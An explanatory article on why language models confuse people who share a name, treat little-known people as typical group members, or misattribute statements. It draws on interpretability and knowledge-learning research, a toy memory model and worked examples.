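# When AI models confuse one person or organization with another, and what this means for acting on their behalf

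## What does it mean for a model to treat two people as one?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots and assistants on them, which people use to learn about and write to other people and to manage their own affairs. The text a model learns from covers a few people at length and most people barely or not at all. One result is merging, which means treating distinct people or organizations as one, whether the mix-up happens inside the model or only in what it writes.

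An invented example shows the different ways a model can treat two people as one. Two women are named Nora Halvik. One is a heart surgeon with an encyclopedia entry and three decades of papers and press profiles. The other is a bookkeeper for restaurants in a small coastal town. She appears online in a staff list and a running club's results, and she uses an AI assistant for her mail and calendar. Each woman is an entity, meaning the person herself rather than her name. Text that refers to one of them, such as "Nora Halvik" or "Dr Halvik", is a mention. The two women are namesakes because they share a name.

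Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot whether Nora Halvik the accountant is any good, and the chatbot praises her work on heart valves. The praise is accurate, but it is about a surgeon who is also named Nora Halvik. This is namesake merging, which means attaching one entity's facts to another with the same or a similar name.

In generic treatment, a model confuses a little-known person with a typical member of a group rather than with another specific person. For example, an accountant asks her assistant to plan her spring, and it blocks out April for tax returns because that is when accountants are busy, even though her clients close their books in September.

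In an attribution error, the assistant misinterprets something it reads while it works and assigns a statement, preference, permission or possession to the wrong person. The two people need not have similar names. For example, Nora, the accountant, shares the assistant with her business partner, who writes that a client may pay late. A week later, the assistant tells the client that Nora agreed to this. Both partners are principals, meaning people or organizations whose instructions the assistant follows or on whose behalf it acts. The surgeon is not a principal, since people only ask the assistant about her. A mistake about her may harm her reputation, while a mistake about a principal can also lead the assistant to take an action that nobody authorized.

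### How a name becomes a representation

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example of "Eiffel tower", which becomes "Eif", "fel" and "tower". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer revises every token's list using the tokens before it. The numbers computed this way for a mention of a person or organization are the model's internal representation of that mention, and its later predictions depend on them.

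A model can get facts about a person from stored knowledge or from context. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the fixed numbers that govern what each layer computes. Context is the text the model can read while answering, including the conversation, any documents found by a search and any saved memories. The model has plenty of stored knowledge about the surgeon but almost none about the accountant, so almost anything specific that the assistant gets right about her has to come from context.

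Most names span several tokens, and the representation of the whole name tends to form at the last of them. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests that this may be because these models process text in order. After "Space", the next word could be "Needle", "Jam" or "Station", so the model can gather facts about the tower in Seattle only once "Needle" has appeared. Even at the last token, the model needs several layers to identify the person named. *Patchscopes* (2024) translated representations into readable descriptions. In one example, the fifth layer yielded only "title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales", which fits several women. Later layers incorporated more of the surrounding tokens.

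As the representation develops, it also picks up attributes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-J, an older model, the words closest to the representation of "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The upper layers then pass such information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested how much recall depends on this step by changing the activity of single neurons, the small units inside a layer. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. When they multiplied the activity of the "Obama" neuron by minus three,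 the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found the same kind of selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities.

They also ran the reverse experiment. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, gave X the representation of an average entity and switched on the neuron for the entity that had been named. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models. The entities were also all well known, so the experiment provides no evidence that models have individual neurons for obscure people.

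Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron, as good recall requires. Namesakes pose the opposite problem, because one name refers to several people. The philosopher Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, separates a generic name, the template "David" that David Hume and David Kaplan share, from the specific names that refer to each of them. A model receives only the generic name. The tokens of "Nora Halvik" are identical for both women, so only the rest of the context can separate them. Word order also matters. Her profession can shape the representation of the name in "the accountant Nora Halvik", but in "Nora Halvik, the accountant" it comes too late and can only affect what the model computes afterwards.

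Rare names are also harder to recover from a model's internal representations. Morand and colleagues tried to reconstruct the exact wording of a mention from the representation of its last token. The best models did this correctly for up to 65% of the mentions in their test set, and a name's frequency in training text affected the result more than its length in tokens. The rate rose to 93% when one of those models could also read the surrounding sentence, and so copy the name from it.

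### Merging, ignorance and fabrication

An assistant can fail Nora Halvik, the accountant, without merging her with anyone. It may be ignorant, meaning it has no facts about her. It may also fabricate, meaning it says something false about her that isn't true of anyone else either. For example, saying that she won a regional business prize in 2014 is a fabrication if neither she nor any namesake won it.

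Researchers have found some internal signs of whether a model has facts about an entity. They look for features, which are directions in a model's internal representation that stand for recognizable properties. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into a small number of active features. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used this tool to find features that respond almost exclusively to entities the model knows about, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Artificially raising a "known entity" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer. A famous namesake could plausibly raise the same feature for the accountant, but the experiment used an invented person and did not test a shared name.

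Substituting the wrong entity may also differ internally from other mistakes. *HalluSAE* (2026) linked one pair of features to errors where a model replaces one entity with another, and a separate pair to errors where it substitutes a wrong number. This helps sort errors by type, but it does not establish that the two entities share a representation.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one error can make another worse. If the model lacks information about the accountant, it can look her up or admit the gap. To avoid fabrication, it should withhold claims that no source supports. An ordinary fact-check has a good chance of catching a fabricated claim, since a search for the 2014 prize finds nothing. But the same fact-check may well pass a claim that merges two people. A search for "Nora Halvik" and "heart valves" returns real papers by the surgeon of that name, and each additional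 result adds more of the surgeon's life to the context. The model needs to check whether the source and the question concern the same woman. More searching also does little to fix generic treatment if the web has nothing about the accountant's working year, so somebody has to ask her. To prevent attribution errors, the assistant needs a reliable record of who said what.

Treating someone generically can overlap with fabrication. If the assistant relies on what accountants usually do to state that the accountant sat a licensing exam in her twenties, it has treated her generically. If she never sat the exam, the statement may also be a fabrication.

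### Why the answer does not reveal the internal state

The restaurant owner sees only a paragraph about heart valves, which several different internal states could have produced. The model may compute nearly the same representation for both women. It may compute two distinct representations but still retrieve the surgeon's facts for the accountant. Or it may have matched the name to the surgeon from the start because one mention of accounting was weak evidence, in which case a longer conversation would have led it to distinguish the two women.

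In the philosopher Joseph Camp's example of this kind of confusion, a man named Fred mistakes two ants in his colony for one, which he calls Charley. MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion* describes Fred as having one "file folder" that receives input from two sources, unlike someone who has two folders and puts information in the wrong one. An observer who only heard these two people talk about ants might not be able to tell which of them had one folder and which had two.

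Experiments give reason to take the two-folder possibility seriously in models. *Before the Word* (2026) reviews several in which a model contained information that it failed to produce. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can hold more factual knowledge internally than it expresses. Biran and colleagues studied questions that depend on identifying an unnamed entity, such as where the writer of a particular song was born. The models identified the unnamed entity in early layers but took the second step, from that entity to the answer, in later ones. Copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. So a model can answer wrongly even when it has much of what it needs to answer correctly. However, these studies used factual questions and chains of relations, and it is still unclear how far the finding applies to namesakes.

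Overlap inside a model also doesn't establish that the model confuses two people or organizations in its answers. In the list of neurons that Yona and colleagues published, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, while New York and New York City have different ones. But one neuron is only a small part of a representation, and the list doesn't show whether the model's answers ever confuse the club with the city. Testing whether two people share an internal representation requires measurements inside the model, while the answers are enough to test whether the model mixes them up there.

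Philosophers also disagree about whom a confused statement is about, which affects what "about the wrong person" means. Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users connect with it. The University of Washington's *Evans* lecture notes retell his example of a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves town, and a hermit who arrives fifty years later and whom the elders mistake for him. If the elders die without passing on anything about the youth, "Turnip" becomes the hermit's name; if enough stories about the youth survive, it can remain his. On this view, "Nora Halvik repairs heart valves" could be a true statement about the surgeon, given to someone who asked about the accountant. Theories that trace a name back through the history of its use allow a different verdict. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine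 a student who has read only that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved it, yet the student who repeats the sentence says something false about Peano. By the same reasoning, a model that takes the name from the restaurant owner's question says something false about the accountant. Camp (2002), in the book *Confusion*, holds that confused statements are neither true nor false, which would apply if the model has one folder for both women. Philosophers also dispute whether a model's names refer to anyone. Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) that they do, through the same causal history that supports human uses of names. Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), rejects that strategy as needlessly controversial. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join human chains of naming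 but thinks their designers' intentions can still make the output true or false. The restaurant owner can leave these disputes open and ask which woman the question was about and whose life supplied the facts in the answer, who are different women in namesake merging.

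## Why are little-known people more likely to be merged?

Training text mentions the surgeon Nora Halvik far more often than it mentions the accountant. The model therefore learns fewer facts about the accountant, and those few compete with stronger associations to other people.

### Interference in a simple memory

A toy memory makes the competition easy to calculate. Each person has a key k, a list of numbers that identifies them, and a fact v, also a list of numbers. Every key is scaled to length 1. The similarity of two keys is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys with nothing in common. The memory stores each fact with a strength n, which represents how often the training text linked the person to the fact.

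To answer a query, the memory compares the query's key with every key it holds. It then adds up all the facts, weighting each by its strength times the similarity. Let A be the surgeon and B the accountant. A query with B's key returns

n_B·v_B + n_A·(k_A·k_B)·v_A

B's key matches itself perfectly, so her fact comes back at full strength. A's fact also comes back, scaled down by the similarity between the two keys. If n_A is 100, n_B is 2 and the similarity is 0.1, the surgeon's fact contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10 and the accountant's contributes 2. The memory therefore returns the surgeon's fact, even though it also holds the accountant's and received exactly the right key. It would return the accountant's fact only if the similarity were below 2/100, or 0.02.

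By contrast, a query with the surgeon's key returns her own fact with a weight of 100 and the accountant's with a weight of 0.2. In this memory, then, the obscure person is mistaken for the famous one rather than the reverse.

The same sum can produce generic treatment. Suppose that instead of the surgeon there are 500 other accountants, all busiest in April, each with a strength of 2 and a similarity of 0.1 to Nora. Each contributes only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in favor of April, but together they contribute 500 × 0.2 = 100, against 2 for Nora's September.

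Context helps by making the keys less alike. Suppose each woman's key combines a part for the name, which both share, with a part for her profession, and the two professions have nothing in common. The similarity between the keys then equals the name's share of the key's squared length.

| Name's share of the key | Similarity | Weight of the surgeon's fact | Weight of the accountant's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
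| 100% | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |

Mentioning accounting once may therefore not be enough, because the profession has to dominate the key before the accountant's fact outweighs the surgeon's. If the question contains only the name, it matches both keys equally well, and the surgeon's fact outweighs the accountant's by fifty to one.

Real models differ from this memory in ways that mostly make the accountant less likely to be confused with the surgeon. They compute their keys afresh from the context, over many layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors rather than just counting mentions, and it can push two similar keys apart. Some steps inside a network also cut weak signals to zero, which could remove the surgeon's contribution. The threshold of 0.02 therefore doesn't describe any actual model. But in real models too, the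 harm depends on rarity and similarity together. A rare person with a very distinctive key is safe, and so are two equally famous people with fairly similar keys.

### What a model learns before it learns about individuals

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies how small models learn about invented people. The standard population had 64,000 members, each with a unique full name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and a current city. The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences to produce many variants of each biography. For each person, they kept five templates per attribute out of training and used them for testing, so the model had to know the fact rather than repeat a sentence.

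The models learned in three phases. They quickly picked up the overall statistics, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Progress then stopped at the level of an ideal predictor that has perfect statistics for the population but no information about any individual. Such a predictor treats everyone generically, spreading its probability for a birthplace over all 800 cities in the data, whoever the person is. The models began to link names to facts only after this plateau, and its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

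During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that recall depends on. Attention lets a token's representation draw on earlier tokens, and recall requires it to carry information from the name to the position where the model must produce the fact. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Real text mentions some people much more often than others. When training text was uneven in this way, the plateau was shorter, probably because the mechanisms a model builds for frequently mentioned people also work for the rest. But the model learned facts about rarely mentioned people last. In one run, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people. By the end of training, the model got the celebrities right but the others only about half the time.

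The researchers tested the models on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. The models began making confident mistakes about these people at almost the same time as they began learning about individuals. They stopped spreading probability across many possible attributes and gave specific, wrong ones instead. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned about, which gave some sign that they were guessing.

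Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which known people shape the model's answers about unknown ones, and they could not test namesakes because every full name was unique. Their data would allow a partial test, though, because they drew surnames from a list of 1,000, so about 64 people in the standard population share each one. If an unknown person's wrong attributes came from people with the same surname more often than expected by chance, that would be evidence of merging by similar name. Otherwise, fabrication would be the better description.

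Teaching a trained model about new people also damaged what it had already learned. In the first few hundred steps of further training, its performance on the original population collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new material only partly helped. The attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that the damage was in the stored associations. A tiny network without attention, trained to match random keys to values, showed the same behavior. Further training worked much better on people who had appeared in the original training data, but rarely. Accuracy on these non-celebrities rose from around 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse.

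A model may also fail to learn about individuals at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters (adjustable weights) recalled almost nothing from the biographies until they made up about 30% of the mixture. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the model's accuracy was still near zero after it was trained on each one about 3,000 times.

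Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and it reduces its overall error more by storing general patterns of web text than by storing where one person went to university. Facts about individuals are worth storing only above a certain frequency, and that threshold is lower for larger models. The percentages come from very small models and shouldn't be applied to commercial ones. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. One remedy that worked was to drop some of the biographies at random so that the others appeared more often, but this doesn't help the people whose biographies are dropped.

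### When common knowledge crowds out rare knowledge

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured competition between common and rare facts. The paper defines overshadowing as a common association suppressing a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In one example, a Qwen chatbot asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning named Yoshua Bengio. The answer fits "machine learning" but doesn't take "African" into account.

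To control how common each fact was, the researchers trained models from scratch on meaningless sequences of tokens. The sequences came in two groups, one common and one rare, that shared most of their tokens but differed in a short distinguishing piece and led to different answers. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common group's answer to the rare group's prompt, then divided that by how often it gave the same answer to the common group's prompt, where it was correct. Otherwise, a model could look good only because it never learned the common answer.

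The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity, which is how many times more often the common group appeared. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 should therefore add about as many errors as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The error rate rose in the same way with relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the distinguishing piece. For example, if a ten-token question about Nora Halvik contains only one token that sets her apart, "accountant", its relative length is 10. If the question grows to twenty tokens with no further clue, its relative length is 20 and the model is more likely to return the surgeon. Both findings fit the toy memory, which returns the surgeon instead of the accountant if the surgeon's fact is much stronger or if the shared part dominates the key.

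Zhang and colleagues also report that the error rate rose with model size, across models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb rare patterns into common ones. The published figures support this effect of size less firmly than the effect of popularity. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives error rates for individual models. On questions about when an event happened, with a popularity ratio of 100:1, Pythia with 410 million parameters made the error 26.3% of the time and Llama 2 with 7 billion made it 70.5% of the time. But these models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average error on meaningless sequences was 77.3%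 at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion, a small increase for a model more than 17 times as large. Raising the popularity ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 made a much bigger difference, increasing the smallest Pythia model's error rate from 46.6% to 95.8%.

The 2025 paper gives individual examples for larger and more recent models, but no error rates. In one, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. This is close to namesake merging, except that the similarity is between paper titles instead of people's names.

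Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of recent models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote paragraphs that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Over 2,925 questions, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families picked the wrong scientist between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. In many of these errors, the model had the information to tell the two scientists apart, since it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

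Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency, and they prove that the more common association overrides the less common one under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is doubtful when the prompt was written to do that. Recent models still make this kind of substitution, but the error rates don't isolate the effect of model size, so they are not good evidence that being larger makes models do it more often.

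Overshadowing also requires the model to have learned the rare fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and checked how highly the models had ranked the correct answer. For common facts, the correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens more than half the time. For obscure facts, its median rank was between 16 and 42, and in over 34% of cases it was not in the top 100. In those last cases, the models may have known too little for anything to be overshadowed, and ignorance is a simpler explanation than overshadowing.

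If a model contains the rare fact, it can be made to produce it without retraining. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method hides words of the question in turn to find the one the model gives too little weight. It then compares the model's predictions with and without that word and favors the answers that depend on it. On the researchers' own test, this raised Mistral 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. In the toy memory, this is like giving more weight to the distinguishing part of the key.

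### Two biographies under one name

Namesakes are a harder case, because the same name leads to both sets of facts. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) ran the closest controlled experiment in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They invented 2,000 people and gave half of them two biographies that differed only in the university or the employer. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these biographies. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on the same people with only one biography per person.

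In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflict appeared at around layer 40. Both versions became steadily more certain of the next word through the middle layers. Then the version without contradictions grew still more certain, while the other grew less certain as the rival answer gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the last few layers of the other three models.

Pham and colleagues then tried to make the models switch answers by changing the activity of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Their most effective method was to multiply by five the activity of the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given. Depending on the model, this changed the answer in 84% to 99% of the invented cases, but in only 48% to 78% of the cases about real entities, where the researchers had set a true fact against a false version of it. A likely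 reason is that real names and facts appear throughout the original training data, in ways the researchers could not control.

They found no sign of a single set of heads that resolves every conflict. It seems more likely that separate pathways retrieve each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer, much as in the toy memory. This is mildly good news for the accountant, since the model may still store a fact it doesn't give, and better context could bring it out. But both biographies in the experiment were equally common, so the result doesn't show that a model retains facts about a little-known person who shares a name with someone famous.

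The conflict may have come so late because the experiment's two biographies describe one person and agree on almost everything, so the model has nothing to separate them by until it must name the university. Two real people with the same name usually differ in profession, town and age as well, and a model could use those differences to tell them apart in earlier layers.

### What an unfamiliar name gives away

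A model that has no facts about a person can still infer something from the name. First names often indicate sex, surnames often indicate a country or region, and fashions in first names give a clue to age. Zucchet and colleagues assigned attributes to names at random, so their model could infer nothing from a name until it had learned about that person. With real names, a model can use these cues to make a narrower guess than it could from the general population alone.

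This could lead to the wrong plan for Nora Halvik's spring even if the model is right about accountants as a group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her name suggests with 80% probability a country where 90% of accountants are busiest in April, and that the figure elsewhere is 40%. The probability that she is busiest in April is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. April is a good guess for a random accountant with that name, but it is wrong for her, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this.

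*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that a language model can often infer a person's nationality from famous people with similar names. Someone who sees the name Tanaka may think of Kakuei Tanaka, a Japanese politician, and conclude that the stranger is Japanese too. Inoshita had a language model do the same. One prompt asked for politicians, scientists and similar figures with the same or a very similar name, and another asked for athletes and entertainers. Each could return up to four people, and the most common nationality among them became the prediction. The method chose correctly among 99 nationalities 81.7% of the time, much more often than when the model was asked for the nationality directly.

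Inoshita imposed this procedure on the model, so it doesn't show what models do on their own, but it does show that namesake merging and generic treatment can overlap. A model could guess the accountant's nationality from the surgeon's without confusing the two women's careers. The guess would look like a reasonable inference from a name, but it would be based on just one other person.

Such inferences can affect how a model treats someone. Inoshita cites work by An and colleagues, who changed the names in hiring decisions and found that language models showed bias by race, ethnicity and gender.

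This would matter less if models declined to answer whenever they lacked facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they respond to rare real ones. Earlier research that it reviews found that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data. If the same is true of people, a model is more likely to invent a plausible life for the accountant than to say it has no information about her.

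### Would larger models or web search solve the problem?

There is good evidence for part of the optimistic view that small models working from memory have these problems and larger models with access to a search engine won't.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, this formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality:

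quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the model's size, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. According to these figures, a model ten times as large can make up for a topic being about 1,600 times as rare. To justify the formula, Smith and colleagues point to the same kind of interference as in the toy memory. If a model has N dimensions in which to store facts, the typical overlap between two unrelated keys is about 1/√N. Reducing that overlap to 0.02 takes 2,500 dimensions, and larger models have more dimensions available.

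Even so, the rarest topics remained difficult. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. Small models gave stock answers. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for first authors across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

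The best models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without that help, and without time to reason first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed pages was 5 percentage points in storage and 21 points in recall. Reasoning before answering narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

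This is encouraging for people with a Wikipedia page, even a rarely read one. Models have mostly learned the facts about them and can recall those facts given the right context. But it is little evidence about the accountant, who has no such page. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar split between recognizing an entity and getting its details right. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognize the subject of the question 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models, but errors in the details fell much less.

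The toy memory suggests why scale helps less with namesakes than with obscurity in general. More training text increases everyone's mentions. If both women's mentions double, the surgeon's strength goes from 100 to 200 and the accountant's from 2 to 4, so the similarity between their keys must still be below 0.02 for the accountant to be recalled correctly. More dimensions make unrelated keys less similar, but the keys of two namesakes are similar because they contain the same name. Adding dimensions doesn't change that unless the model also makes better use of the context.

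Most people will also continue to be mentioned rarely. Smith and colleagues found that the frequency of scholarly concepts is inversely proportional to their rank raised to the power of 1.23. If mentions of people follow a similar curve, the most-mentioned person appears about 5,000 times as often as the thousandth, and almost everyone alive ranks far below the thousandth.

For the rarest topics, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval, which means having the model look up documents instead of relying on stored knowledge. The model then doesn't need to remember the accountant, provided a page about her exists and the search finds it. But if a search for her name returns ten pages about the surgeon and one staff list, the context has the same kind of imbalance as the training data. Adding the accountant's town or employer to the search makes the two women easier to tell apart, for the same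 reason that a larger share of context did in the toy memory. The assistant can add these details only if it has them and has noticed that the name might belong to more than one person.

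## Do models keep different people apart internally?

Since the same tokens spell the surgeon's name and the accountant's, any internal difference between them has to arise in later layers, from the surrounding text. Researchers can look for that difference by comparing the model's representations of many mentions of the name, without asking the model anything about either person.

### Do mentions of one entity end up close together?

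*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It used 164,516 sentences from Wikipedia, with labels showing which of 7,877 entities each mention referred to. The sentences included 602 ambiguous names, such as "Oxford", which could mean the English city, its university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency.

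They gave the model every sentence twice and recorded the representation of each mention's last token in the second copy, so that words after a name could also affect its representation. When the model reaches the second "Nora Halvik, the accountant", it has already read "accountant" once. The model has less information in an ordinary conversation, where a user may mention her profession only after her name, or never.

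Sakata and colleagues next shortened the representations. Each one in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and at that length even random vectors score 0.99 out of 1 on the researchers' measure of separation, so the measure isn't informative. With 20 numbers, random vectors score 0.01 and Llama 2 7B still scores 0.91. The researchers chose the 20 directions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. A high score therefore shows that the representation contains the information needed to tell entities apart, but not that the model uses it.

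The measure starts with a center for each entity, which is the average of the representations of all its mentions. Each mention is then assigned to the group with the nearest center. Purity is the share of a group's mentions that refer to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that fall in that entity's own group.

Suppose ten mentions lie nearest to the accountant's center, and six of them are really about her. The purity of her group is 6/10, or 0.6. If the data contain eight mentions of her in all, two have landed in other groups, and her inverse purity is 6/8, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two figures:

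F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Sakata and colleagues used F1 to measure how well models keep apart different entities with the same name and bring together different names for the same entity. At their best layers, the models scored 0.80 to 0.89 on the first task and 0.66 to 0.84 on the second. These scores summarize F1 over easy and hard cases, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows how Llama 2 7B's scores changed across layers, alongside two baselines.

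| Representation | Same name, different entities | Different names, same entity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 32 (the last) | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| One random vector for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| A new random vector for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

At layer 0, the model has not used any context, so it does no better on shared names than a system that gives each name one fixed vector. A single layer accounts for most of the improvement. By layer 8, mentions of the country Georgia and the US state of Georgia form separate groups. Connecting different names for one entity takes more layers, and the score drops toward the end, possibly because the upper layers are involved in predicting the next word.

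When a sentence contains useful clues, even fairly small and old models represent namesakes differently within a few layers. This is good evidence that a shared name doesn't force a model to use a shared representation.

### What the scores leave out

The baselines make the result look a little less impressive. A new random vector for each mention contains no information about anyone, yet it scores 0.67 on shared names. Part of the reason is that each mention is included when its own entity's center is calculated, which moves the center slightly toward that mention. When only two or three entities share a name, this small advantage is often enough to match the mention to the right one. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.87 is therefore a fairer estimate of what the model contributes than the improvement from 0.38 to 0.87.

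The same effect makes the method unsuitable for the rarest people. If the data mentioned the accountant only once, that mention would be her center. Its distance from the center would be zero, so it would count as correctly grouped no matter what the model had done. Sakata and colleagues removed all entities with fewer than five mentions because so few examples give unreliable centers. The remaining entities had about 21 sentences each on average. The study therefore doesn't show whether models keep the least-mentioned people apart.

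F1 also gives more weight to whichever namesake appears more often. Suppose the data contain 90 mentions of the surgeon and 10 of the accountant. The model puts all of the surgeon's mentions and nine of the accountant's in one group, and the accountant's remaining mention in another. Overall purity is 91/100, because 90 mentions in the first group and one in the second belong to the most common entity in their group. Overall inverse purity is 99/100, because the most mentions of each entity found in a single group are 90 for the surgeon and nine for the accountant. F1 is therefore about 0.95, even though the model has misplaced nine of the accountant's ten mentions. Sakata and colleagues reduce this problem by including names that are divided more evenly between entities, but they don't report separate scores for the less common namesake.

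Many of their ambiguous names are probably also easier to resolve than "Nora Halvik" when two people share that name. "Ohio" can mean the state or the Ohio River, and a sentence about the river usually makes clear which one it means. Two accountants with the same name in neighboring towns would appear in much more similar sentences. The method can also detect confusion only between entities that are both in the data. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model could confuse Barack Obama with Michelle Obama without affecting the score if either were missing.

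### Does separation inside the model improve its answers?

Different representations help a user only if the model's later computations make use of the difference. Sakata and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first test, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[name] was founded in" for 40 organizations. Half had several similar names, and half had very different ones. The researchers replaced one of an organization's names with another and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. On average, 71% of the answers agreed for organizations with similar names, compared with 39% for the others. For example, the model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 but the "Red Crescent" to 1919. This fits the finding that very different names are harder to bring together internally. But the researchers didn't change the representations, so another difference between the two groups,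 such as how well known the organizations are, could also explain the result.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers took the representation of a mention, such as San Diego, and inserted it into Llama 2 13B in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" One option was correct, and the other was the entity with the most similar representation, such as San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on entities with better-separated representations, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

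Inserting a representation into an artificial question may not reflect how the model normally works. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to use a separation score to predict how often a model will confuse two people in its answers.

### What survives when the name is lost

Researchers can also study a representation by trying to turn it back into a name. Morand and colleagues found that this works less well for rare names, and their published failures suggest what information remains when the exact name is lost. These five come from a random sample of 20 failures by Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

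| Name in the text | Name the model produced | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber | Surname |
| David Boon | J. Boon | Surname |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | Italian football |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie | Norwegian skiing |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | South Korean football |

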